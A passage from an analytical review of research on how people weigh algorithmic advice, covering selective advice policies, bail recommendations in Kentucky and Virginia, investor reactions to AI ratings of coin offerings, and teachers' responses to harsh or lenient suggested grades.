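Even with those weights, simply comparing the always-advised group with the learned group would be misleading, because the two groups received advice about different cases. Suppose people give upward advice a weight of 0.5 when the defendant's record looks alarming and 0.2 when it does not, and 30% of upward scores concern alarming records. The average weight on upward advice is then 0.29 when people see every score, but 0.5 under a policy that shows upward scores only for alarming records. The asymmetry would seem to have grown by 0.21, even though people responded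 to each score in the same way.

A policy that mostly withheld advice when the gap was small would also raise the average weight people give to advice, since they often ignore advice very close to their own estimate. Noti and Chen report that their approach helped participants learn, so the mix of upward and downward advice may have changed during the experiment.

The random group is a better comparison for the always-advised group because chance decides which scores its participants see, so the cases with scores should be similar on average in the two groups. A difference in asymmetry between them would be good evidence that the frequency of advice matters, as long as the messages shown with the scores did not also differ in what they implied about the participant's estimate.

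Wolczynski and colleagues' 2026 experiment has the same problem with messages. Participants chose among four or five answers to personal finance questions, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. The group with selective advice read in its instructions that the AI offered recommendations "only when they would be highly valuable to you". When the AI withheld its advice, participants saw a notice that none was available. If people follow such advice more often, they may be responding to its rarity or to the promise of quality, and the instructions alone don't show which.

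A missing score is also informative to someone who knows the policy. Under the omniscient policy, a participant who estimates 80% and sees no score could infer that the score is also 80%, that it is lower and the defendant violated, or that it is higher and the defendant did not. Since few scores are above 80%, a missing score would usually support the high estimate. A complete account of how a selective policy affects people's estimates would therefore include the cases without a score, for which the weight on advice is undefined.

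### When high-risk flags are common

The frequency of advice can also change in one direction only. Many risk tools flag a case when its score passes a threshold, so lowering the threshold produces more high-risk flags from the same scores. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, modelled how this might affect judges. They measure responsiveness as the probability that a judge follows the recommendation when it differs from the decision the judge would otherwise have made.

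Their "capacity constraint" model assumes that judges become less responsive as the share of past cases flagged as high-risk rises, because a judge can act on only so many warnings. Their "treatment exposure" model assumes that judges become more responsive as they see recommendations in a larger share of cases, because people like to decide consistently and may ignore a tool that appears only now and then. This is the opposite of the scarcity effect, in which more frequent advice has less influence. In another model, judges become less responsive as they see the tool make more mistakes.

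The models affect how to interpret a trial that shows a tool in half of a judge's cases. Suppose a judge's baseline responsiveness is 0.5, and seeing the tool in every case would add 0.4. Responsiveness is then 0.7 in the trial but 0.9 in full use, so the trial underestimates the tool's effect. Suppose instead that responsiveness falls from 0.5 by 0.4 times the share of cases with a high-risk flag, and that half of all scores produce a flag. Responsiveness is then 0.4 in the trial and 0.3 in full use, so the trial overestimates the effect. The scarcity effect would bias a trial in the same direction as the capacity constraint, and the bias could be large if judges resembled Noti and Chen's participants.

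Raji and Liu tested their models with simulations based on data from a court experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. When they lowered the threshold, so that the tool recommended detention more often, its measured effect on decisions fell. This drop follows from the assumption built into the models, and is not evidence that real judges respond less when such recommendations are common. Raji and Liu describe the evidence on limited capacity as mixed, since some researchers have found that people with limited capacity rely on algorithms too much.

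The capacity model also does not produce a directional asymmetry by itself. In its formula, frequent high-risk flags make the judge less responsive to every recommendation, including recommendations to release. An asymmetry would appear if judges became less responsive only to the warnings. The more often a tool flagged high risk, the weaker its upward pull would then be relative to its downward pull. By the same reasoning, if the learned policy made upward advice rare, participants might have given that advice extra weight, which would partly offset the policy's tendency to lower their estimates. None of this work measured whether scarcity affects responses to upward and downward advice separately.

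Responding less to common flags can be reasonable, because a lower threshold makes each flag weaker evidence. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If the algorithm flags every score above 70%, the average flagged score is 85% and the average unflagged score is 35%. If it flags every score above 30%, those averages fall to 65% and 15%. Someone who reads the flags correctly should therefore raise their estimate less after a flag, and lower it more when there is no flag, if the threshold is lower.

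Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, varied such a threshold with 150 professional loan specialists. The specialists approved or denied simplified versions of real applications and earned a $0.10 bonus for each correct decision. Some saw no AI score, some saw the score itself, and others learned only whether it was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. Those who learned whether the score was above 50% made the correct decision 4 percentage points more often than those who saw the full score, and 6 points more often than those without AI. They were also about 7% faster than those who saw the full score.

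Dreyfuss and Hoong had favored the 50% threshold on theoretical grounds, because someone relying on the AI alone would switch between denying and approving a loan at that point. The experiment shows that the threshold affects accuracy when real professionals make the decisions. Its main measure was the accuracy of approvals, so it does not show whether the professionals responded more to good or bad news about an applicant, or whether that balance changed with the threshold.

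### Other rules for withholding advice

An algorithm's recommendation can change what a person is willing to risk as well as what they believe. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, modelled a judge who faces worse personal consequences for a mistake if it went against the algorithm's recommendation. For example, a judge who releases a defendant the algorithm recommended jailing may face public anger if the defendant then commits a crime.

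Without a recommendation, the judge in their model jails a defendant whose risk is above

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

where c₁ is the cost of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble and c₂ is the cost of releasing someone who does. If the algorithm recommends jail, the additional cost d of a mistaken release lowers the threshold to c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + d). With c₁ and c₂ both equal to 1 and d equal to 2, the threshold drops from 50% to 25%. A judge who puts the risk at 30% will release the defendant without a recommendation, but jail the same defendant if the algorithm recommends it. If going against a recommendation to release carries no such cost, that recommendation leaves the threshold at 50%. The judge's decisions are then more responsive to warnings than to reassurance, even if the judge's estimates give both the same weight.

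McLaughlin and Spiess show that, under certain conditions, the algorithm should make recommendations less often when the judge has more to lose by overruling it. They also propose that it make no recommendation when its prediction least clearly favors one decision over the other. The judge can then use what they know about the case without fear of contradicting the algorithm, and the lack of a recommendation itself suggests that the risk is intermediate.

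McLaughlin and Spiess's proposed rule differs from the learned policy in borderline cases. If both errors are equally bad, the algorithm is least certain when the risk is near 50%, so the rule withholds advice there, while the learned policy would show it in both directions. The rule also does not depend on the person's own estimate. It withholds a score of 50% from a judge who started at 20% and from one who started at 80%, so it does not favor correcting overestimates.

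Two other approaches take account of how likely people are to follow advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, proposed algorithms for making a series of decisions. The algorithms learn how often a person follows the machine's advice and advise only at critical moments. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, simulated a person who loses interest in an AI after redundant advice. In their main simulation, each correct recommendation that the person did not need reduces the chance of following the next one by 30%, so five in a row reduce it from 100% to about 17%. The chance recovers when advice prevents a mistake or when the person makes a mistake without advice.

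Across 100 simulated decisions, 91% were correct with well-timed advice, 85% when the AI always advised, and 77% when it never did. The advantage disappeared when the simulated person was right only 80% of the time on familiar tasks, because the best policy was then to advise every time. The simulation used no human data and assumed that the AI was never wrong, but it suggests an explanation other than scarcity for the low weights in Noti and Chen's always-advised group. In the earlier Update data, the score matched the initial estimate in about 30% of cases, so participants who always saw the score probably saw many that gave them no new information.

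*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes an advisor for categorical decisions that takes into account how harmful each error is and how likely the person is to accept the advice. The relative harm of the two errors can reverse the direction that a selective policy favors. Suppose a person would decide "no", the algorithm's advice would be "yes", and missing the event is C times as bad as a false alarm. Accepting the advice reduces the expected loss when the risk of the event is above 1 / (1 + C). If the errors are equally bad, this threshold is 50%, and for an uncommon event most useful advice is downward. If missing a cancer is 32 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold is about 3%. Many more decisions not to refer would then be worth correcting, and the advisor would advise against a referral only for patients whose risk was below 3%.

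An advisor that considers the chance of acceptance before speaking can strengthen an existing asymmetry. Suppose advice is worth 10 units if a doctor accepts it, and each interruption subtracts 4. If the doctor accepts half of the warnings and 30% of the reassurances, a warning gains 5 units on average, which is more than the interruption subtracts, but a reassurance gains only 3. An advisor that learned these rates would stop giving reassurances. The advisor in *The Value of AI Advice* estimates acceptance from the model's confidence and the person's confidence, without a separate term for direction. It could therefore overestimate how often this doctor would accept its reassurances and underestimate how often the doctor would accept its warnings.

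## Bail judges and recommendations to release or detain

A judge setting bail usually makes a single decision and records no estimate of risk beforehand, so court data can't show how far the score was from the judge's own estimate or how much weight the judge gave it. The data can show whether judges decide differently when they see a recommendation. If judges release 16 of 100 similar defendants without a recommendation and 22 with one, the recommendation led to about six more releases. The judges may have come to see those defendants as less risky, or become willing to accept more risk.

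A recommendation to release or detain combines a risk score with a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. A score of 30% can therefore come with a recommendation to release in one state and to detain in another.

### Kentucky's recommendations for leniency

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a change in Kentucky law that added recommendations to a risk tool judges already had. After an arrest, a court officer scored a 12-question checklist and phoned a judge, who set bail within a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge whether the defendant's risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), but did not give the score itself. The judge mainly decided whether to require money for release. Defendants who cannot pay stay in jail. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes a Kentucky man jailed for 83 days before trial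 because he could not pay $7,500.

From June 2011, the law recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk, and the checklist stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk". About 90% of cases qualified for lenient bail under the new law, but before it judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%.

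Albright analysed about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. In low- and moderate-risk cases, the rate of lenient bail started at 31% and rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, where little changed.

To isolate the recommendation's effect on borderline cases, Albright compared defendants just below the high-risk cutoff (13 points) with those just above it (14 points). After the law changed, defendants with 13 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail. This gap was partly due to other differences, since defendants with 13 points also had a milder risk label and were less likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Those differences existed before the law changed too, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation.

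The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so part of the 6.2 percentage points could come from judges hearing the level for the first time. Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The jump there was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the estimated effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Judges gave lenient bail to 16% of defendants with a score of 14, so this is an increase of 30 to 40%. An earlier draft, Albright (2024), put the increase for borderline cases at almost 50%, and McKay repeats that figure.

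The same effect looks smaller when expressed as a switching rate. If 84% of borderline defendants would otherwise have faced money bail, the recommendation changed only 5 to 7% of those decisions. The estimate is also less certain than the narrow range suggests, because the range covers only the adjustment for risk levels and the data include less than three months from before the law.

### Different effects for Black and white defendants

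Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk received lenient bail at similar rates. In the 2024 draft, Albright found that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendations, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

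Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect arose because some judges followed it more than others. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose caseloads had a 10-point higher share of Black defendants responded about 4 points less to the recommendation. In the online experiments on defendants awaiting trial, the same participants judged both Black and white defendants, so differences between courts could not have produced the racial pattern there.

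Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed counties may expect the recommendation to protect them less from criticism. But the link between caseload and response was no longer statistically significant once Albright controlled for whether a county was rural, so it may reflect some other difference between rural and urban counties. The main text of the 2025 version omits the racial analysis.

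### Cover for a lenient mistake

People can see a judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have caused no trouble. Albright's explanation for the Kentucky result starts from this imbalance. A judge who follows a recommendation to release can share the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature that wrote the recommendation. The judge then has less to lose by being lenient, even if the judge's estimate of the risk stays the same.

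The best evidence for this comes from defendants whom judges already knew to be low risk. About 7% of the cases were misdemeanors in which the defendant had no points on the checklist. Judges should have learned almost nothing from hearing that such a defendant was "low risk", yet the rate of lenient bail for this group rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Albright also cites reports that during a similar reform in New York, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

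These findings make it hard to argue that the recommendations worked only by informing judges about risk, but they don't establish that concern about blame was the reason. The recommendation was part of a statute, and some judges may have followed it because they thought they should do what the legislature asked. Others may have wanted to avoid giving a reason on the phone, even though that took little effort. The recommendation could also have informed judges in less obvious cases, because "moderate risk" had no number attached. A judge who had taken it to mean a 40% chance of trouble might reasonably lower that figure on learning that the legislature wanted such people released.

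Nor does Kentucky show whether judges respond more to recommendations for leniency or for harshness, because the law contained only the lenient kind.

### Low and high scores in Virginia

Virginia's courts used risk scores to recommend both lighter and harsher sentences. In the early 2000s, the state added the scores to its sentencing guidelines for people convicted of nonviolent felonies and for sex offenders. For nonviolent offenders, a low score brought a recommendation to divert them from jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the upper end of the recommended sentence. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just on either side of each score cutoff.

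| | Nonviolent offenders just inside the low-risk group | Sex offenders just inside the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| What the score changed | Recommended diversion from jail or prison | Raised the top of the recommended sentence range |
| Chance of incarceration | 6 points lower | 6 points higher |
| Sentence length | About 23% shorter | 34% longer |

The effects on incarceration are the same size, but this is weak evidence that judges gave both kinds of advice equal weight. The two kinds of advice applied to different offenders, and a recommendation to avoid prison altogether calls for a much bigger change than permission to give a longer sentence. Judges followed the recommendation to avoid prison less than half the time.

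Total incarceration among nonviolent offenders did not detectably change, although people with low scores received shorter sentences. Judges must therefore have become harsher on those with higher scores, even though the reform was meant to divert low-risk people. Defendants who did not qualify for diversion may have looked more dangerous to judges than they would have before the scores existed.

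Among sex offenders, by contrast, incarceration rates and average sentences fell after the tool was introduced, even though it could only authorise longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from political blame. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. Many judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. Judges may also have concluded from the scores that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, though the tool only ranked offenders and gave no probabilities. The group was small, so the result is suggestive at best.

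How judges responded to a high score also depended on the defendant's age. Young people reoffend more and so receive higher scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Full compliance with the recommendations would have raised the incarceration rate of defendants under 23 by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but the actual increase was 4 points. According to Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023), young defendants received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants with the same score, and Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than others with the same score, after adjusting for the guidelines, the judge and other measures of risk. These gaps may not be responses to the score, since judges might have sentenced these groups differently even without it.

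The appendix also shows that the score predicted reoffending poorly. If one person who reoffended and one who did not were picked at random, the person who reoffended had the higher score only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), the published version of the study, found no detectable gain in public safety. Judges who gave the score little weight may have been using it sensibly.

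### The cost of defying a warning

Cover makes it cheaper for a judge to follow a recommendation to release. The model by McLaughlin and Spiess, introduced earlier in connection with withholding advice, instead makes it expensive to defy a recommendation to detain. In full, it has four steps:

1. A designer chooses a rule that turns the algorithm's information into a recommendation, either "safe" (detain) or "risky" (release).
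2. The judge sees the recommendation along with private information, such as how the defendant answers questions in court.
3. The judge detains or releases.
4. If the decision turns out to be a mistake, the judge bears its cost, plus an extra cost if the decision went against the recommendation.

The designer counts only the ordinary loss from mistakes, but the judge also counts the extra loss and so follows recommendations more often than the designer would like.

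The earlier example assigned both mistakes the same ordinary loss. Suppose instead that detaining a harmless person carries a loss of 1, and releasing someone who offends carries a loss of 3, or 6 if the recommendation was to detain. For a judge who puts the risk at 20% after considering everything known, the expected loss from detention is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The expected loss from release is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 without the recommendation and 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 with it, so the judge releases in the first case and detains in the second, despite holding the same belief about the risk. The recommendation lowers the risk above which the judge detains from 25% to about 14%.

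One reason McLaughlin and Spiess give for why decision-makers might be reluctant to go against a recommendation is institutional. A bad outcome may lead to an audit, a lawsuit or public anger, and a choice that went against official advice is harder to defend. On this account, judges should be much more reluctant to release a defendant against a recommendation to detain than to detain one against a recommendation to release, because a needless detention rarely comes to light.

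The other reason is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Suppose the judge compares each outcome with the result of following the recommendation, and counts losses double. A mistaken release against advice then counts as 6 instead of 3, and a mistaken detention against advice as 2 instead of 1. The threshold falls from 25% to 14% after a recommendation to detain, and rises to 40% after a recommendation to release. The two shifts are equal in log-odds, so loss aversion alone would make judges respond equally to both recommendations on that scale.

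*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* compares actual judges' bail decisions before and after competitive partisan elections. Shortly before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. Fear of defying a warning could explain this pattern, but so could judges becoming tougher on dangerous-looking defendants before an election while ignoring the algorithm.

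A judge who follows recommendations too closely wastes private information, but that matters only if the information would have improved the decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. Penalizing overrides might improve those judges' decisions, but it would worsen the decisions of the other 10%.

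### Why the best recommendation can differ from the best decision

McLaughlin and Spiess use a simple example to show why the best recommendation for an algorithm to give a judge can differ from the decision it would make alone, even when the judge faces no extra penalty for going against the recommendation.

Suppose the algorithm and the judge each receive a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the two numbers are unrelated. The defendant will offend if they add up to 1 or more. If the algorithm's number is 0.4, the chance of an offense given that number is 40%. If a needless detention counts as a loss of 1 and a mistaken release as a loss of 3, an algorithm acting alone should detain whenever its number is above 0.25.

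The judge, however, can combine the recommendation with a second number, and will be cautious without any help. What the judge needs from the algorithm is information. If the algorithm recommends detention above a cutoff m, and the judge then responds in the best way, the average cost per case is

0.375 × [m² + (1 − m)²]

The two terms are squared because each recommendation leaves the judge with a range of possible numbers, and the loss from that uncertainty grows with the square of the range's width. The sum of the terms is smallest when the two ranges are equally wide, at m = 0.5. The average loss is then about 0.19, compared with 0.23 if the algorithm recommends its own best decision (m = 0.25) and 0.375 if it makes no recommendation. If the algorithm's number is 0.4, it should therefore recommend release, although it would detain the defendant if it made the decision itself.

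An extra penalty for defying warnings moves the best cutoff a little further. If the judge's loss from a mistaken release against advice is 6, the best cutoff rises to about 0.51, so the algorithm recommends detention slightly less often. Even if the judge never defied a warning, the cutoff would rise only to 0.57. The halfway point is specific to this example, in which every number is equally likely. In general, the best recommendation depends on what the judge already knows and how the judge will respond.

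### One mechanism or two

Cover and fear both affect a judge's loss from a mistaken release, and we can distinguish them only by comparing both with a third situation, in which the judge has no recommendation. The table shows the risk above which a judge would detain, using the same losses as before. It assumes that cover halves the loss from a mistaken release, from 3 to 1.5.

| What changes the judge's costs | No recommendation | Release recommended | Detention recommended |
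|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of defying a warning | 25% | 25% | 14% |
| Cover for leniency | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| Both, or loss aversion | 25% | 40% | 14% |

Judges in Kentucky became more lenient without receiving any recommendation to detain, so if they were responding to the personal consequences of their decisions, fear of defying a warning cannot be the only reason. The election result suggests that such fear matters, but it comes from different judges and includes no comparison with cases that had no recommendation. In Virginia, people on one side of each cutoff received a recommendation and those on the other side did not. But once a court uses scores in every case, judges may treat the lack of a favorable recommendation as a warning. The comparison can therefore mix the effect of fear with the effect of the protection from blame that a favorable recommendation gives judges. There is some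 evidence for each mechanism, but no study has measured both in the same judges.

Even with all three situations, decisions alone would not show why a judge's threshold changed. Halving the weight given to a mistaken release and doubling the weight given to a needless detention both raise the threshold to 40%, because only the ratio of the two weights matters. A judge who feels protected when releasing people would therefore make the same decisions as one who dislikes contradicting a recommendation to release.

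An experiment could separate these explanations by giving judges the same written cases and scores, and randomly adding a recommendation to release, one to detain, or neither. Asking judges to estimate risk before and after would show whether the recommendation changed their beliefs. The researchers could also vary whether anyone else would see the recommendation. If it stays private, the effects of cover and fear of blame should weaken, but the effect of loss aversion should not. If the same judges respond most to both cover and warnings, a general sensitivity to blame would be the simplest explanation.

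Existing court records could provide another test in places where judges face elections and receive recommendations both to release and to detain. If blame drives both effects, judges should follow both kinds of recommendation more often before an election. If they are only trying to look tough, they should follow release recommendations less often during that period.

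## Investors and graders: when the negative verdict pulls harder

Advice about investments can help show whether people respond more to high numbers or to warnings, because a high investment rating is good news while a high cancer score is bad news. In the main study, experts gave more weight to an AI's criticism of a project than to its praise. In a related pattern, teachers deferred more to an algorithm than to a colleague only when the suggested grade was too low.

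### Advice against investing

In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, Basu, Dennis and colleagues used two randomized experiments, a field study and interviews to study experts who evaluate investments with advice from AI. The AI significantly influenced the experts' evaluations when it advised against investing, but not when it advised in favor. The experts did not show this asymmetry with human advice.

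*Human Decision Making in AI Augmented Systems*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers (Basu, Garimella and colleagues), analysed ratings of 2,783 initial coin offerings, in which startups raise money by selling their own crypto tokens. The ratings came from ICObench, a website where an AI called Benchy scored each offering as soon as it appeared, using measurable facts about the team, the offering, the product presentation and the marketing. Human experts, who could see Benchy's score, then rated the team, vision and product from 1 to 5 and wrote a review.

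Basu and colleagues counted an AI rating above 4.3 as high because about 15% of the AI's ratings were above that level, about the same as the share of projects that succeeded. They estimated how much the experts' ratings rose with each additional point in the AI's rating. Their statistical model was meant to separate the AI's influence from project qualities that affected both ratings. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

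| AI ratings included | Expert ratings | Rise in expert rating per AI point | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,339 | 0.47 | −0.08 to 1.03 |
| Low (up to 4.3) | 6,891 | 1.14 | 0.29 to 1.98 |
| High (above 4.3) | 2,448 | −2.02 | −6.02 to 1.98 |

The experts' ratings followed the AI's ratings when the AI's were low, but had no detectable relationship to them when the AI's were high. Cutoffs of 4.0 and 4.6 gave similar results.

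This is weaker evidence of asymmetry than it seems. The estimate for high ratings is so imprecise that its interval includes the estimate for low ones, and the two estimates differ by only about 1.5 standard errors. Some of the imprecision is unavoidable because high ratings vary little, all falling between 4.3 and 5.

The slope also does not measure whether a high AI rating raises an expert's rating. Suppose experts would have given some projects a 4.0 on their own, but give them all a 4.5 when the AI rates them above 4.3. The AI's high ratings have raised each expert rating by half a point, but the slope among these projects is zero.

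"Low" and "high" also do not correspond to downward and upward advice. The experts gave no initial estimates, and their average rating was 3.8. An AI rating of 4.2 counted as low but would have been upward advice for an expert inclined to give a 3.8. The randomized experiments are better evidence that advice against investing has more influence.

The experts had little reason to follow the AI in either direction, because it distinguished successful projects from failures about as well as chance. The experts did only slightly better. Basu and colleagues counted a project as successful if its token still traded above zero a year later. The team's first results, in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Decision Making on ICO Platforms* (Basu, Han and Garimella, 2019), suggested that experts followed the AI whether it was right or wrong. In an article by Gies College of Business (2020),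 Garimella said that people were good at calling out overrated projects but "struggled with championing for something good that is underrated". An expert who fails to champion an underrated project has accepted a low rating that was wrong, so the asymmetry would lead investors to miss good projects more often than to back bad ones.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

*Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* bases its explanation on two kinds of knowledge that experts use to assess an investment. Explicit knowledge can be written down and checked, such as how much money a startup wants to raise. Tacit knowledge is hard to put into words, such as a sense that a team has vision or that an idea is original. The experts believed that AI could use explicit knowledge well but doubted that it could use tacit knowledge.

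A good investment has to meet both explicit and tacit criteria, so failing the explicit ones is enough to reject it. When the AI advised against a project, the experts could believe that it had relied only on explicit knowledge, which they trusted it to have. A correct recommendation to invest would also have required tacit knowledge, so they doubted that the AI had good grounds for one. When it recommended investing, they examined the project themselves, focusing on the tacit criteria, and often ended up disagreeing with the AI.

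This explains why experts would not simply accept a recommendation to invest, but it does not fully explain why the recommendation had no significant effect. Suppose 40% of projects meet the explicit criteria and half of those also meet the tacit ones, so 20% of all projects are good. An AI that checks only the explicit criteria, and checks them perfectly, rejects the other 60%. Its rejection should lower an expert's estimate that a project is good from 20% to 0%, while its approval should raise it to 50%. The approval should therefore move the expert further than the rejection, even though the AI has no tacit knowledge.

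The result is different for an expert who has already read about the project and found no obvious flaw. Suppose this expert is 90% sure that the project meets the explicit criteria but thinks it has only a 20% chance of being good. The AI's approval raises that estimate only to about 22%, because the expert expected it, while a rejection again lowers it to 0%. The explanation therefore works best if experts expect most projects to pass the AI's check. On ICObench, only 26% of the expert ratings were for projects the AI had rated above 4.3. If the experts also treated 4.3 as the dividing line, approval was the less common verdict and should have been more informative to them.

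If the explanation is right, experts should also follow a favorable AI rating more readily for the team, whose experience an AI can look up, than for the vision. Basu and colleagues reported similar results for team, vision and product in the field data. That counts somewhat against the explanation, though the estimates for high ratings are too noisy for a good test.

A simpler possibility is that experts trust the verdict that usually turns out to be right. More than 80% of coin offerings failed, so even an AI that rated them at random would be right more than 80% of the time when it predicted failure and less than 20% of the time when it predicted success. An expert who remembered how each kind of prediction had turned out would learn to trust low ratings and doubt high ones, even though the ratings contained no information. *Decision-making on online crowdsourced platforms* (Basu, 2023)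 treats the likelihood of the outcome as a possible influence on experts, alongside the AI's perceived ability. Comparing a market where most projects fail with one where most succeed would help separate this explanation from the one based on tacit knowledge, because the need for tacit knowledge would be the same in both.

### Whether human advice rules out loss aversion

Basu and colleagues first explained the field results by loss aversion. In a market where most projects fail, a loss-averse expert has good reason to heed a low rating and doubt a high one. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* rejects this explanation because human advice did not produce the same asymmetry. Loss aversion should make an expert give more weight to warnings than to encouragement, whether the advice comes from an algorithm or a colleague.

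The argument holds only if the experts gave human advice enough weight for an asymmetry to show. Suppose loss aversion doubles the weight that experts give to any warning. If they give an AI's encouragement a weight of 0.2, they give its warnings 0.4, and a study of moderate size could detect the difference. The same study would probably miss the difference between a weight of 0.03 for a colleague's encouragement and 0.06 for the colleague's warnings. Human advice may have had about that little influence in the field data. *Asymmetric Influence in AI-Augmented Systems* (Basu, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) reports that the experts who followed low AI ratings were not influenced by other human experts.

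Loss aversion could also depend on the source of the advice. An expert might feel worse about losing money on an AI's recommendation than on a respected colleague's, because the colleague can share the responsibility. That expert would be wary of encouragement from an AI but not from a colleague, partly because of loss aversion.

The human comparison is therefore good evidence against one version of the explanation, in which experts take human advice seriously and fear losses equally whoever advises them. The evidence would be stronger if human advice had clearly moved the experts both up and down by similar amounts, and if the asymmetry were significantly larger for AI advice than for human advice. Finding a significant asymmetry for only one kind of advice does not establish that the two asymmetries differ.

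### Harsh and lenient grades

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how teachers responded to suggested grades that were too high or too low. They recruited 1,339 teachers across Greece and gave each one a student's exercise with five answers marked correct or incorrect, along with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The teachers then gave their own grade.

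For half of the teachers, four of the five answers were correct, so the work deserved an 8 and the suggested grade of 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one answer was correct, so the work deserved a 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Goulas and colleagues also randomly assigned teachers to be told that the 5 came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system. The suggestion was always 3 points from the fair grade, and both fair grades were 2 points from the nearer end of the scale. This avoids the unequal gaps and unequal room to move that complicate many other comparisons.

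The main outcome was the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair grade, which is larger when the teacher stays closer to the wrong suggestion. The last two rows of the table below divide this distance by the 3-point error, as a rough substitute for the weight on advice.

| | Too harsh (work worth 8) | Too lenient (work worth 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from fair grade, colleague's suggestion | 1.38 | 1.93 |
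| Average distance from fair grade, algorithm's suggestion | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Distance as a share of the error, colleague | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Distance as a share of the error, algorithm | 0.53 | 0.60 |

When a suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' grades were further from the fair grade if they believed the suggestion came from an algorithm rather than a colleague. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or about 22% of the distance when they believed it came from a colleague. When the suggestion was too lenient, the difference was −0.11 points (−0.63 to 0.41). That interval includes the effect found for harsh suggestions, so the result does not rule out an equal effect for lenient ones.

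Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between the harsh and lenient cases when they analysed both together. By a rough calculation from the separate estimates, the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, though this ignores any correlation between teachers in the same county. There is fairly good evidence that the algorithm label pulls grades down, but weaker evidence that it pulls them down more than up.

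The shares in the table suggest that teachers in this experiment gave high suggestions more weight than low ones. For the algorithm's suggestions, the share was 0.60 when they were too lenient and 0.53 when they were too harsh. For a colleague's suggestions, the shares were 0.64 and 0.46. The algorithm label reduced the apparent upward asymmetry from 0.18 to 0.08 but did not create a downward one.

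Even the upward asymmetry may not be real, because no group of teachers graded the work without a suggestion. Teachers may be reluctant to give anyone a 2. If they would have given the weak work a 3 on their own, an average final grade of 3.81 would mean that they moved only 0.81 of the 2 points toward the algorithm's suggestion, a weight of about 0.41. That is below the 0.53 for harsh suggestions, assuming teachers would have given the strong work its fair 8, so a one-point difference in the unaided grade for the weak work is enough to reverse the result.

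### Why teachers might accept a harsh algorithm

After grading, the teachers rated the source of the suggestion on its ability, responsibility, intentions and fairness, and on how well they understood its reasoning. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings to explain the label's effect. For harsh suggestions, they attribute about 73% of the effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. The figures sum to more than 100% because the two ratings overlap. On this account, teachers changed an algorithm's harsh grade less because they considered the algorithm competent and accountable.

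That account is hard to reconcile with the ratings. Teachers rated the algorithm's ability lower than a colleague's in both cases, though the difference was smaller for harsh suggestions. If teachers defer more to a source they consider able, they should have deferred less to the algorithm than to a colleague. Teachers also gave the ratings after grading, so some may have chosen them to justify what they had just done.

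Tacit knowledge is another possible explanation. In written comments, teachers said that a fair grade can depend on a student's illness, learning difficulties or home life, and doubted that AI could take these into account. Three quarters of the comments with reservations were about such moral or ethical blind spots. These circumstances usually justify a higher grade than the answers alone deserve. A generous grade from a colleague may therefore reflect knowledge of the student, while one from an algorithm is probably a mistake. A harsh grade doesn't require such knowledge, so teachers have less reason to question one from an algorithm.

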